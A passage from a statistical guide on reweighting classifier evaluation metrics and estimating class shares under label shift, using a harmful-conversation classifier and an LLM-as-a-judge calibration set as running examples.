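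The choice makes no difference to precision, because N would cancel from the numerator and denominator. Precision does depend on whether the evaluator uses the planned rates or the class sizes. In the sample with 530 harmless conversations, the planned weights of 4 and 196 give a precision of 0.302 if recall and the false positive rate are still 0.90 and 0.04. An evaluator who knows that the population has 2,000 harmful and 98,000 harmless conversations can compute Q/H from the actual class counts in the sample, which gives 0.315. Q/H weights always add up to the number of examples in the test set, so the two estimators coincide again once the weights are rescaled to add up to N.

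When Dobi and colleagues have exact logged view counts for a segment of traffic, they use them as the denominator. Otherwise, they estimate the denominator from the sample. An evaluator can similarly run the classifier on all 100,000 conversations and count the flags, which requires no labels. Based on the matrix, the count should be about 5,720. If it were 9,000, the evaluator should suspect the rates, the shares or the assumption that selection depended only on the label.

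### Weighting curves

Weighting by class leaves a ROC curve unchanged, but the curve needs weights when examples within a class have different weights, as in health surveys that sample some regions or age groups more heavily. Recall at a threshold is then the total weight of the flagged positives divided by the total weight of all positives. *Design-Based Inference for the AUC with Complex Survey Data* (2026) warns that ignoring the survey design can bias estimates.

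AUROC compares pairs of cases, so weighting it strictly requires the probability that both members of a pair enter the sample. *Connecting population-level AUC and latent scale-invariant $R^2$ via Semiparametric Gaussian Copula* (2019) points out that surveys often don't publish these pairwise probabilities. An evaluator who draws the two classes independently can calculate them by multiplying the two cases' selection probabilities.

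A precision–recall curve needs class weights at every threshold. The table shows the running example's classifier at thresholds from strict to loose. The current threshold gives 450 and 20 flags.

| Harmful flagged, of 500 | Harmless flagged, of 500 | Precision, test set | Precision, weighted | F1, test set | F1, weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 0.996 | 0.836 | 0.666 | 0.626 |
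| 375 | 5 | 0.987 | 0.605 | 0.852 | 0.670 |
| 450 | 20 | 0.957 | 0.315 | 0.928 | 0.466 |
| 490 | 100 | 0.831 | 0.091 | 0.899 | 0.166 |
| 500 | 500 | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.667 | 0.039 |

To summarise the curve in one number, the evaluator multiplies the precision at each threshold by the gain in recall since the previous one and adds up the products:

average precision at share Q = Σₖ (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁) · precisionₖ(Q)

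This comes to 0.965 on the raw test set and 0.624 after weighting. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) computes the same quantity for detectors that check whether an attacker has taken control of an AI agent, at attack rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%. The method uses every positive example at every rate. An evaluator who instead discarded harmful conversations until they made up 2% of the test set would have about 10 left.

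At the strict end of the weighted curve, one false positive can change precision a lot. The precision of 0.836 in the top row depends on a single false positive that represents 196 conversations. With no false positives it would be 1, and with two it would be 0.718.

Weighting also changes which threshold looks best. On the raw test set, F1 peaks at the current threshold, but the weighted F1 peaks at the stricter one that flags 375 harmful conversations. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports the same problem in medical imaging, where decision rules tuned on a development dataset did not carry over to data with different class shares. Anyone tuning a threshold on a test set sampled by label should therefore apply the weights first and measure final performance on other data. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* avoids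 reusing the test set by taking thresholds from the training data. Its main threshold flags 80% of the training positives.

Rescaling only the false alarms gives the same precision. *Machine learning for early prediction of circulatory failure* (2019) tests a warning system on two intensive-care databases with different shares of positive cases. To make the precision–recall curves comparable, it multiplies the number of false alarms in one database by a constant that matches its class shares to the other's. In the running example, the constant would be 49: 450/(450 + 20 × 49) = 0.315. Scoring whole alarms requires a substitute for the share of positives, because an alarm system has no natural count of the alarms it correctly didn't raise. The paper uses the area under the precision–recall curve of a random alarm system, run on each database with the same rule for silencing repeated alarms.

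### Weighting calibration bins, the Brier score and log loss

A calibration plot sorts cases into bins by predicted probability and compares the average prediction in each bin with the share of positives, both of which need to be weighted. A bin whose true share of positives is 0.10 might contain 49 harmful and 9 harmless test conversations, and weighting recovers that share as (49 × 4)/(49 × 4 + 9 × 196) = 196/1,960 = 0.10. A summary such as the expected calibration error, which averages the gap between prediction and outcome over all bins, also needs the weighted size of each bin. The bin in this example holds 5.8% of the test set but only about 2% of the traffic.

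The weighted Brier score is Σ wᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²/Σ wᵢ, where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ the label. With class weights, this equals Q times the mean squared error on harmful conversations plus (1 − Q) times the mean squared error on harmless ones. If Q is 0.02 and those errors are 0.10 and 0.015, the score is 0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.015 = 0.0167.

That number is right for the population but not very informative about the rare class. If the error on harmful conversations doubled to 0.20, the score would rise only to 0.0187. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* (2023) criticizes the Brier score for this, noting that naive systems can look good when one class is rare. The Brier skill score helps by comparing the model with a naive forecast. A forecast of 0.02 for every conversation scores 0.0196, so the model removes about 15% of the naive error originally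 and less than 5% after the doubling. Reporting the two class errors separately also helps, since neither needs a weight.

*Log loss* is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true label. Weighting it leads straight to the estimator that Manski and Lerman developed for choice-based samples. They multiply each person's term in the log-likelihood by the population share of that person's choice divided by its sample share, and look for the parameters that maximise

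Σᵢ [Q(yᵢ)/H(yᵢ)] · log P(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Reversing the sign and dividing the sum by the total weight gives the weighted log loss. An evaluator computes this loss once, for a finished model, whereas Manski and Lerman search over many possible models for the one with the lowest loss.

The guide to choicer simulates 3,000 people choosing among four options with population shares of 0.355, 0.150, 0.330 and 0.165, then samples 300 people who chose each option. A model fitted to this sample without weights predicts a share of about 0.25 for every option. Fitted with weights, it predicts 0.358, 0.149, 0.330 and 0.163. Weighting barely changes the estimated effects of the two attributes with fixed coefficients.

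King and Zeng describe a simpler fix for logistic regression, which is to fit the model without weights and then subtract a constant from its intercept. The constant equals the shift that label-only selection causes in the log-odds, which is log 49 in the running example. This correction is slightly more efficient than weighting if the logistic form is correct. If the form is wrong, which they think is common in social science, weighting can do better in large samples.

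Econometricians later developed more efficient estimators than Manski and Lerman's, which Imbens calls inefficient. Cosslett (1981), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimator for Choice-Based Samples*, proved that an alternative meets a standard criterion of efficiency, and Imbens proposed one that is equally efficient and much easier to compute. Evaluators can still use class weights, because the gains come from assuming a formula that links the features to the label. Someone scoring a finished classifier assumes no such formula, and averaging within each class and combining the averages by Q already makes full use of the labelled data.

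### How much a wrong class share matters

The weights are only as accurate as the class share used to compute them. The next table varies the assumed share of harmful conversations while holding the classifier's recall at 0.90 and its false positive rate at 0.04.

| Assumed harmful share | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5% | 0.102 | 0.183 | 0.960 |
| 1% | 0.185 | 0.307 | 0.959 |
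| 2% | 0.315 | 0.466 | 0.959 |
| 4% | 0.484 | 0.629 | 0.958 |

An evaluator who assumes a positive share of 2% when the true share is 1% reports a precision of 0.315 instead of 0.185. Accuracy hardly changes, because the classifier correctly labels nearly the same fraction of each class.

Writing the precision formula in terms of odds makes the dependence easier to see:

precision/(1 − precision) = [Q/(1 − Q)] · (recall/false positive rate)

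The last factor is 0.90/0.04 = 22.5, and the evaluator can measure it on the test set without any weights. Differentiating gives the effect of a small error in Q:

relative error in precision ≈ [(1 − precision)/(1 − Q)] · relative error in Q

At the current threshold the multiplier is about 0.70, so overstating the share by 10% overstates precision by about 7%. At the strictest threshold, where precision is 0.836, the multiplier is only 0.17. An error in the share therefore distorts estimated precision most when most of a classifier's flags are false alarms.

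When the share is uncertain, the guide to choicer suggests repeating the calculation over plausible values and reporting how the results change. Flores and colleagues include a probability distribution over possible populations in their definition of the evaluation problem. A decision may not require an exact share. If the moderation team wants at least half of all flags to be right, it only needs to know whether harmful conversations make up more or less than about 4.3% of the total. This break-even share comes from the odds formula, as 1/(1 + 22.5).

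### Testing the formula across pools

The three pools in *Prevalence Determines Precision* allow a real test of the precision formula. The detector tries to find the times of economic announcements by scanning the price of S&P 500 futures for sudden moves, and official release records show which detections are correct. One pool has 140 Federal Reserve meetings, all with an announcement. Another has 200 first Fridays of the month, 82% with an announcement, and the third has 1,569 mid-month business days, 10.5% with one.

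The average precision was 0.955 in the first two pools but only 0.183 in the mid-month pool, for which the formula gave 0.177.

That prediction used the recall measured in the mid-month pool itself, which nobody would know before labelling that pool, and a false positive rate of 0.361 derived from theory. Recall also varied. Calculated from the published counts, it was 0.90 for the Federal Reserve meetings, 0.68 for the first Fridays and 0.66 for the mid-month days.

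A fairer test uses only the first-Friday pool, where the detector caught 111 of 164 announcements and fired on 11 of the 36 days without one. With those rates (0.68 and 0.31) and a share of 10.5%, the formula predicts a precision of 0.206. This is further from 0.183 than the published prediction but much closer than 0.955. The Federal Reserve pool alone could not be used for this test because it contains no negatives from which to estimate the false positive rate.

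### Multiplying weights from several strata

Test sets often over-represent several groups at once. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines security flaws in "skills", packages of instructions and code that people add to AI agents. Its automated scanner flagged 26.1% of 31,132 skills. The paper also categorises a sample of 1,218 skills, half from each of two marketplaces and 40% with bundled scripts. In the full collection, 64.4% of skills came from one marketplace, skills.rest, and only 11.5% had scripts.

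The raw rate of vulnerable skills in this sample was 38.7%. To correct it, Liu and colleagues computed a weight for the marketplace (0.644/0.50 = 1.29 for skills.rest) and another for scripts (0.115/0.40 = 0.29 for skills that have them), then multiplied the two. The weighted rate was 27.3%.

The correct weight for a skill is the population share of its combination of marketplace and script status, divided by the sample share of that combination. Multiplying separate weights for marketplace and script status gives the same answer if the two are independent in both the population and the sample. Liu and colleagues don't report the joint shares, so a reader can't check whether they are independent.

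The error from multiplying the weights can still be bounded. If the two attributes are independent in the sample, the product weights imply that skills.rest skills with scripts make up 0.644 × 0.115 = 7.4% of the population, but the true share could be anywhere from 0 to 11.5%. The resulting error in the vulnerability rate equals the error in that share times the interaction, which is how much more scripts raise the rate in one marketplace than in the other. Even if the interaction were 20 percentage points, the error could not exceed about 1.5 points. Multiplying the weights was an unverified shortcut, but it probably caused little error.

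More seriously, the sample also deliberately over-represents rare types of vulnerability. Selecting skills because they are vulnerable raises the measured rate, and neither the marketplace weight nor the script weight corrects for this. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between 27.3% and 26.1% to sampling variation and differences between manual and automated labelling, but the uncorrected oversampling could explain some or all of it. A class weight would require the true share of vulnerable skills, which is what they were trying to estimate. If they had oversampled on the scanner's output instead, they could have computed weights from its results on the whole collection.

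The same paper applies class weights to a separate validation set of 200 skills, 63 of them vulnerable (31.5%). The scanner caught 52 of the vulnerable skills and wrongly flagged 8 of the 137 benign ones, for a raw precision of 86.7% and a recall of 82.5%. Liu and colleagues give vulnerable skills a weight of 0.83 and benign ones 1.08, and report a weighted precision of 84.5% and a weighted recall of 83.8%. These figures don't match their counts, which give a weighted precision of 52 × 0.83/(52 × 0.83 + 8 × 1.08) = 83.3%. Recall should stay at 82.5% because every vulnerable skill has the same weight. The differences are small, but if recall changes after class weighting, something other than the class weights must have affected the calculation.

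They also attribute the high share of vulnerable skills in this set to their oversampling of flagged skills. Selection then depends on the output of the scanner under test, which inflates recall, and class weights can't correct this.

### Sampling by a risk score

Dobi and colleagues also sample in a way that favours violating content, but they know every probability. Each day Pinterest draws content to label, with a chance proportional to

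(views)^ν · (risk score^γ + ε)

The risk score comes from existing safety models. Pinterest sets both exponents, ν and γ, to 1, so an item with twice the views or about twice the risk score is twice as likely to come up in any draw. A language model then labels the sampled items. In three policy areas, this sampling produced 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times as many violations per label as sampling by views alone.

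Risk scores correlate with the label, since that is why they are useful, and a sample drawn this way contains far too many violations. The estimate is still valid because the system calculated each item's probability from its views and score before anyone labelled it. Dividing by that probability removes the effect of the sampling, however good or bad the score is. The estimator is a ratio:

share of violating views = Σ (views · label/probability) / Σ (views/probability)

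With both exponents at 1, the view counts cancel and each sampled item's weight is proportional to 1/(risk score + ε). An item with a score of 0.8 is about 40 times as likely to be sampled as an equally viewed item with a score of 0.02, so it gets about one fortieth of the weight. The small constant ε gives items with a score of zero some chance of selection, which positivity requires. Items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median.

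The weighted confusion matrix works here too, except that each example has its own weight. Suppose the evaluator of the harm classifier splits the 2,000 harmful conversations by risk score, samples half of the 1,000 high-risk ones and a tenth of the 1,000 low-risk ones, and finds that the classifier catches 490 of the 500 sampled high-risk conversations and 82 of the 100 sampled low-risk ones. The raw recall is 572/600 = 0.953. Class weights would not change this, because they give every harmful example the same weight. Individual weights of 2 for high-risk examples and 10 for low-risk ones give a recall of (490 × 2 + 82 × 10)/2,000 = 0.90.

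Dobi and colleagues tested the method in a simulation where the risk score became worse over time at separating violating content from the rest. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, while the confidence intervals widened by 27% when the deterioration was moderate and 63% when it was severe. When Pinterest replaces the model that produces the scores, the team computes the estimate with both the old and the new scores and checks that the results agree within their statistical uncertainty.

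## Estimating the weights from unlabelled data

Pinterest's system records the probability of every draw, but an evaluator who inherits a test set often has neither that record nor reliable class shares. The evaluator may still have the month's unlabelled traffic. In the running example, a classifier can score all 100,000 conversations without anyone reading them. If selection depended only on the label, those scores and the labelled test set determine the class weights.

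The share of traffic that the classifier flags is a poor estimate of the harmful share. The classifier flags 5.72% of the traffic, nearly three times the true harmful share of 2%, because most of its flags are false alarms. Igiraneza, Fraser and Hinch (2025), in *Estimating prevalence with precision and accuracy*, describe the same problem for a model that uses a virus's genetic sequence to predict whether it resists an antibody treatment. The share of sequences that the model classifies as resistant can be far from the true share.

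### The confusion-matrix method

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, correct the count with a method they call black-box shift estimation. Every case that the classifier assigns to class i has some true label j, so the predicted class shares in the population are

q(i) = Σⱼ P(prediction i | Y = j) · Q(j)

Under label-only selection, the classifier makes each kind of error at the same rate in the test set as in the population. The conditional probability therefore equals C(i, j)/H(j), where C(i, j) is the share of test examples with prediction i and label j. Writing w(j) for the class weight Q(j)/H(j) gives

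q(i) = Σⱼ C(i, j) · w(j), or in matrix form Cw = q

The evaluator measures C on the test set and q on the unlabelled traffic, then solves for w. In the running example the equations are

0.45 · w(harmful) + 0.02 · w(harmless) = 0.0572

0.05 · w(harmful) + 0.48 · w(harmless) = 0.9428

and the solution is 0.04 and 1.96, the same weights that the known class shares give. With two classes there is a shortcut:

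Q = (flagged share − false positive rate)/(recall − false positive rate) = (0.0572 − 0.04)/0.86 = 0.02

Epidemiologists know this formula as the Rogan–Gladen estimator. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a forerunner of their method in 1966. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) already treats the confusion-matrix method as the standard procedure.

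Any classifier can be used to estimate the weights, including one that nobody plans to deploy. When the weights are already known, comparing the actual number of flags with the number in the weighted confusion matrix is a useful check. But if the evaluator estimates the weights using the classifier under test, this comparison can't reveal a problem, because the weights were chosen to make the two numbers agree.

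### What the method requires

Lipton and colleagues prove that the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow, under three conditions. The test set and the population must differ by label shift alone. Every class in the population must appear in the test set. C must be invertible, which for two classes means that recall differs from the false positive rate. A classifier that flags everything or flags at random fails this last condition. The classifier can otherwise be biased, inaccurate or badly calibrated.

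The evaluator can use the labelled examples to check whether C is invertible, but not whether label shift holds. The method does not need full label shift, and neither does evaluating a single model. Igiraneza and colleagues assume only that the classifier's scores have the same distribution within each class in both samples, an assumption they call "weak prior probability shift".

How fast the estimate converges depends on the classifier and on both sample sizes. With n labelled cases, m unlabelled cases and k classes, Lipton and colleagues show that with high probability

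squared error of w ≤ (constant/σ²) · (‖w‖² · log n/n + k · log m/m)

Here ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared class weights, and σ is the smallest eigenvalue of C, which measures how well the classifier separates the classes. σ is 0 if the classifier cannot tell two classes apart. For a perfect classifier, σ equals the smallest class share in the test set, so a balanced test set helps. Scoring more unlabelled conversations shrinks only the second term, so once m is large, the remaining error comes from the labelled examples.

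### Sampling error in the running example

The estimate of 2% depends heavily on a false positive rate measured from 20 flags among 500 harmless conversations. A 95% interval for that rate runs from 0.026 to 0.061. At 0.026, the formula gives a harmful share of about 3.6%. At 0.061, it gives a slightly negative number, which the evaluator would have to treat as zero. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) notes that the usual procedure also sets negative weights to zero.

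The standard error of the estimated share is approximately

(1 − Q) · (standard error of the false positive rate)/(recall − false positive rate) = 0.98 × 0.0088/0.86 = 0.010

This standard error is half the quantity being estimated. Labelling about 200 randomly drawn conversations would give the same standard error. Error in recall adds only about 0.0003, because so few conversations are harmful.

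A stricter threshold works better for a rare class because it leaves fewer false alarms to subtract. The table shows the same calculation at four thresholds, using only the 95% interval for the false positive rate.

| Harmful flagged, of 500 | Harmless flagged, of 500 | Flagged in the population | Range for the harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 250 | 1 | 1.2% | 0.1% to 2.3% |
| 375 | 5 | 2.5% | 0.2% to 2.8% |
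| 450 | 20 | 5.7% | 0 to 3.6% |
| 490 | 100 | 21.6% | 0 to 5.9% |

Even the narrowest range spans a factor of more than ten.

The uncertainty grows again when the evaluator uses the estimated share to compute precision. If the harmful share were known to be 2%, the interval for the false positive rate would put precision between 0.23 and 0.41. With the share estimated from the flags, precision could be between 0 and 0.56. The range is wider because an error in the false positive rate now affects precision in two ways. If the true rate is higher than the measured one, there are more false alarms and fewer harmful conversations than the evaluator thinks, and both lower precision.

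An outside figure for the harmful share, Q, is therefore very useful. An evaluator who has one and has counted the flags in all the traffic can compute precision as Q · recall/flagged share, without the false positive rate. The remaining error comes from recall, and the interval for precision is 0.30 to 0.32.

### Shrinking unstable weights

Solving Cw = q can go badly wrong when the evaluator has few labelled examples, because the estimated C may land close to a matrix with no inverse. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*, point out that the estimated weights can then be arbitrarily far off. They write w as 1 + θ, so that θ = 0 means the two populations have the same class shares, and choose the θ that minimises

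‖Cθ − b‖ + Δ · ‖θ‖, where b = q − C1

C1 is C times a vector of ones, which gives the predicted class shares in the labelled data. The first term measures how far the weights are from reproducing the predicted shares in the population. The second term penalises large shifts, and Δ is an upper bound on the likely error in C. The norms are not squared because a squared penalty could shrink large shifts too much. The final weights are 1 + λθ, with λ between 0 and 1 and closer to 0 when data are scarce.

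On the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10, with large shifts and plenty of unlabelled data, this reduced the error in the weights by an order of magnitude compared with earlier methods.

Shrinking towards 1 makes sense for somebody who trains a model and expects a mild shift, but an evaluator who suspects heavy oversampling has good reason to believe the weights are far from 1. In the running example, λ = 0.9 would turn the correct weights into 0.136 and 1.864, giving a harmful share of 6.8% and a precision of 0.62, about twice the true value. The rule proposed by Azizzadenesheli and colleagues would set λ to 1 here, because 100,000 unlabelled conversations are far more than it requires. With a weak classifier or little traffic, an evaluator would do better to shrink towards the weights implied by a rough guess at the harmful share.

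### The expectation-maximisation method

The confusion-matrix method uses only the classifier's decisions, so a conversation that barely crosses the threshold counts the same as a blatant one. Saerens and colleagues use the classifier's probabilities instead. Let g(x) be the probability of harm that the classifier gives to conversation x, calibrated for the test set's mix of classes. The method starts from the test-set share, Q₀ = H, and repeats two steps. The first revises each conversation's probability to fit the current estimate of the share:

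pₛ(x) = (Qₛ/H) · g(x) / [(Qₛ/H) · g(x) + ((1 − Qₛ)/(1 − H)) · (1 − g(x))]

The second takes the average over the N unlabelled conversations as the new estimate:

Qₛ₊₁ = (1/N) · Σ pₛ(xᵢ)

Suppose the classifier in the running example gives only two scores. If it is calibrated on the test set, it gives each flagged conversation 0.957, the test-set precision, and each of the others 50/530 = 0.094. The first average over the real traffic is

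0.0572 × 0.957 + 0.9428 × 0.094 = 0.144

The next estimates are 6.1%, 4.0% and 3.2%. After ten rounds the estimate is 2.1%, and it settles at 2%.

Each round increases the likelihood of the unlabelled data, which is the probability of the observed scores if the current share were correct. Saerens and colleagues warned that the procedure might stop at a local maximum. Alexandari and colleagues later proved that the log-likelihood is concave, so the procedure reaches the global maximum.

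With two scores, maximum likelihood and the confusion-matrix method give the same answer. More generally, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (Garg, Wu and colleagues, 2020) shows that the confusion-matrix method is roughly equivalent to maximum likelihood after all cases with the same predicted class have received the same score. Merging the scores this way loses information. In experiments on synthetic data, MNIST and CIFAR-10, maximum likelihood with finer scores had a mean squared error 2 to 10 times lower, depending on the size of the shift.

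### Why expectation-maximisation needs calibrated scores

The finer scores help only if they are accurate. Garg and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated on the labelled data and its confusion matrix is invertible. They also give an example with two overlapping normal distributions in which any miscalibration leaves an error that more data cannot remove. That error grows in proportion to the shift in class shares, so heavy oversampling makes it worse.

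To see how large the error can be, suppose the two-score classifier is overconfident and gives flagged conversations a score of 0.99 instead of 0.957, and the others 0.02 instead of 0.094. It still flags the same conversations, so the confusion-matrix method still estimates 2%, but expectation-maximisation now converges to 4.9%.

The scores also have to be recalibrated on the balanced test set before they are used in the formula. A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary traffic gives flagged conversations a probability of only 0.315, which is its precision on that traffic. Putting those scores into the formula with H = 0.5 would give an estimated harmful share of zero, because every score is below one half.

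The choice of recalibration method also matters. Temperature scaling, which is popular for neural networks, divides the classifier's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Alexandari and colleagues found that it often leaves a systematic bias, so that the average predicted probability of a class differs from its actual share. Adding a separate correction for each class largely removes this bias. For two classes, the result is Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve to the scores. Alexandari and colleagues also replace H in the formula with the average calibrated score on the held-out labelled data, and prove that without this replacement the method estimates a shift when there is none.

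With these corrections, expectation-maximisation did better than the confusion-matrix method and its regularised version on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a set of retinal photographs from diabetes patients. Without calibration, it did worse than the unregularised confusion-matrix method.

The original experiment by Saerens and colleagues contains a different warning. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each class and applied it to samples of 1,000 cases with different class shares. The table gives averages over ten runs.

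| True share | Expectation-maximisation | Confusion matrix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% |
| 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% |
| 80% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% |

Both methods pulled the estimate towards the training share of 50%, and the confusion matrix did so more strongly. A likely reason is that the researchers measured the confusion matrix on the training cases, where the network makes fewer errors than on new ones. An evaluator who underestimates the false positive rate counts some false alarms as true positives. An old benchmark whose examples have leaked into a model's training data would cause the same bias.

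Newer work supports and refines the likelihood approach. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (Lecestre, 2025) gives theoretical grounds for the robustness that earlier researchers observed in practice. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, 2026) proposes another estimator that works with any classifier that outputs probabilities. This estimator consistently beat expectation-maximisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10, at different levels of calibration and shift.

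### Confidence regions for the weights

Each of these methods produces a single set of weights. Lipton et al. and Azizzadenesheli et al. also give error bounds, but the bounds contain unspecified constants, so an evaluator can't turn them into an interval.

Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct regions that contain the true weights with a guaranteed probability at any sample size. Their method, MaC-LP, begins with a confidence interval for every entry of C and q. Marking lower ends with a minus and upper ends with a plus, the region consists of all non-negative weights that satisfy, for each predicted class i,

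Σⱼ C⁺(i, j) · w(j) ≥ q⁻(i) and Σⱼ C⁻(i, j) · w(j) ≤ q⁺(i)

The true weights satisfy Cw = q. Because weights are never negative, Cw is smallest when every entry of C is at the lower end of its interval and largest when every entry is at the upper end. The true weights therefore satisfy both inequalities whenever all the intervals are correct. Conversely, any weights that satisfy the inequalities solve Cw = q for some C and q within the intervals, so the region is the smallest that the intervals allow. Linear programming then finds the lowest and highest value of each weight in the region.

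The earlier approach, interval Gaussian elimination, solves the equations step by step with intervals in place of numbers. Its result contains every solution that the intervals allow, so it contains the MaC-LP region and can't be narrower. It is usually wider because the elimination can use both ends of one interval in the same calculation. In a two-class example from Li and colleagues, one entry of C lies between 0 and 0.1. Elimination uses 0.1 at one point and 0 at another, which no single matrix allows, and gets a lower bound of 0.111 for the second weight when the true minimum is 0.118.

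Li and colleagues compared the two approaches on news articles (AGNews), images (MNIST and CIFAR-10) and news items with both text and pictures (N24News). They trained ten classifiers for each dataset and ran 1,000 repetitions for each of 56 combinations of shift and sample size. MaC-LP gave shorter intervals throughout. In a separate simulation, elimination's intervals were on average about 1.2 times as long as MaC-LP's with two classes and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200. The choice between them therefore makes little difference for a classifier with only two classes, such as harmful and harmless.

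In the running example, the inequalities give a 95% confidence range of zero to about 5% for the harmful share. This is wider than the range of zero to 3.6% because it covers the error in all the entries at once.

The same paper uses conformal prediction to test what happens when researchers treat estimated weights as known. Conformal prediction gives each case a set of possible labels that should contain the correct one with a chosen probability, here 90%. When class shares shift, building these sets requires class weights. With the true weights, coverage (the share of sets that contain the correct label) reached 90%. With weights from the confusion-matrix method, it fell clearly below 90% when the labelled and unlabelled samples had only 100 cases each, and also under extreme shifts on N24News. These weights were right on average, but the sets were built without accounting for their error.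 Using the most cautious threshold given by any weights in the confidence region kept coverage above 90% but made the sets larger.

Igiraneza and colleagues use a Bayesian method. They sort the scores into bins, then estimate the prevalence and each class's score distribution together, so that the interval reflects uncertainty from both the labelled and unlabelled samples. In tests on simulated data, HIV antibody resistance data, and product and film reviews, their intervals became narrower than those of existing methods as the classifier improved and as the labelled sample grew relative to the unlabelled one. The advantage would probably be smaller for an evaluator with 1,000 labels and 100,000 unlabelled conversations.

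Every method in the next table assumes that scores have the same distribution within each class in the test set and the population.

| Method | What it needs from the classifier | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confusion matrix | Different error patterns for different classes | Unstable with few labels; ignores how confident each score is |
| Regularised confusion matrix | The same | Can pull the weights towards 1 |
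| Expectation-maximisation | Calibrated probabilities as well | Miscalibration causes an error that more data won't remove |
| Binned Bayesian estimate | Scores whose distributions differ between classes | Depends on the choice of bins |
| MaC-LP | The same as the confusion matrix | Wide regions with few labels |

With two classes and a few hundred labels, the sensible default is to run expectation-maximisation on scores recalibrated to the test set and compare the result with the confusion-matrix estimate. A large gap between the two estimates suggests that the calibration is poor or that their shared assumption is wrong.

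### When label shift fails

Suppose the false positive rate is 0.05 in real traffic but 0.04 on the test set, perhaps because the harmless test examples came from an easier month. The classifier then flags 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.7% of the traffic, and the estimated harmful share becomes (0.067 − 0.04)/0.86 = 3.1%, although the true share is still 2%.

The error in precision is worse. True precision has fallen from 0.315 to 0.269 because there are more false alarms, but the evaluator reports 0.42. The formula attributes every extra flag to an increase in harm, so additional false alarms raise the estimated precision.

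Li and colleagues simulated the effect of such a failure on conformal prediction. They generated five classes of points and increased the variance of the points in the target population by 20%. Coverage should have been 90%.

| Weights | Coverage, smallest sample (50) | Coverage, largest sample (100,000) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True class weights | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Confusion-matrix estimate | 86.6% | 87.0% |
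| MaC-LP intervals | 91.7% | 87.7% |

Even the true class weights could not restore coverage, because the features within each class had changed. While the confidence intervals were wide, they happened to make up for this. As the sample grew, they narrowed around the wrong values, and coverage fell to about the level obtained with the point estimate.

The paper also tests classifiers on real photographs, training them to recognise objects in street scenes from Singapore and applying them in Boston. Class shares differ a lot between the two cities. Trailers, for example, make up 0.15% of the objects in Singapore and 3.8% in Boston, which gives them a weight of about 26. The objects and streets probably look different too. Coverage stayed below 90% even with the true weights, but the confidence regions kept it above 90%. Given the simulation, this is probably more because the regions are wide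 than because they are valid.

*RLSbench* (2023) compared many methods for adapting models when class shares and the features within classes both change, and found existing methods brittle. *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025) weakens the label shift assumption. It lets class shares change differently across groups defined by an observed variable, and requires the remaining features to be stable only within each class and group. A moderation team could use the language of the conversation as that variable. The method would then handle a test set that oversampled harmful conversations more heavily in English than in Thai, but not one that favoured blatant cases within each language.

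An evaluator can check the assumption by estimating the harmful share at several thresholds. If the assumption holds, the estimates should agree up to sampling error. In the example with a false positive rate of 0.05, the current threshold gives 3.1%, while a stricter threshold whose error rates had not changed would still give 2%. But with 500 harmless examples, that gap is only slightly more than one standard error. Comparing thresholds also can't reveal a failure that shifts every estimate equally. If 1% of the traffic is a new kind of harmless conversation that the classifier scores exactly like a harmful one, the estimate at every threshold will be about one percentage point too high.

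A few new labels are more informative than unlabelled data. If a reviewer reads 200 randomly chosen flagged items from the current traffic, the share that are harmful estimates precision directly, without assuming label shift. The standard error is about 0.03, which is small enough to distinguish a precision of 0.27 from one of 0.42.

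## Correcting an automated judge whose calibration set was sampled by label

Many evaluators now have one language model, called a *judge*, grade another's answers, because human graders are too slow and expensive to read them all. Humans grade only a small *calibration set*, which shows how often the judge is wrong. The target population is every answer from the tested model, Y is the human verdict (correct or incorrect), and S = 1 if a human graded the answer. The evaluator wants to estimate the model's accuracy, the share of all its answers that humans would mark correct.

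The calibration set often has a different share of correct answers than the test set. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) explain in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that researchers tend to build calibration sets in advance to study the judge's errors and then keep them fixed, while the answers under test keep changing. Their procedure deliberately samples by label, starting with, say, ten correct and ten incorrect answers and then calculating how many more of each to collect.

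Sampling by label requires knowing the labels first, and Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that this can take extra human reading. If the model is right 80% of the time, someone has to read about 500 randomly chosen answers to find 100 wrong ones. Those 500 answers are enough to estimate accuracy directly, with a standard error of 0.018, so the judge is hardly needed. A calibration set sampled by label therefore makes most sense when the labels already exist, for instance from an earlier project.

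### The Rogan–Gladen estimator

The previous section's shortcut for two classes, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, also works with a judge in place of the harm classifier. Sensitivity is now the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and specificity the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. If θ is the model's true accuracy, the judge accepts a share p of all answers:

p = θ · sensitivity + (1 − θ) · (1 − specificity)

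Solving for θ gives the estimator:

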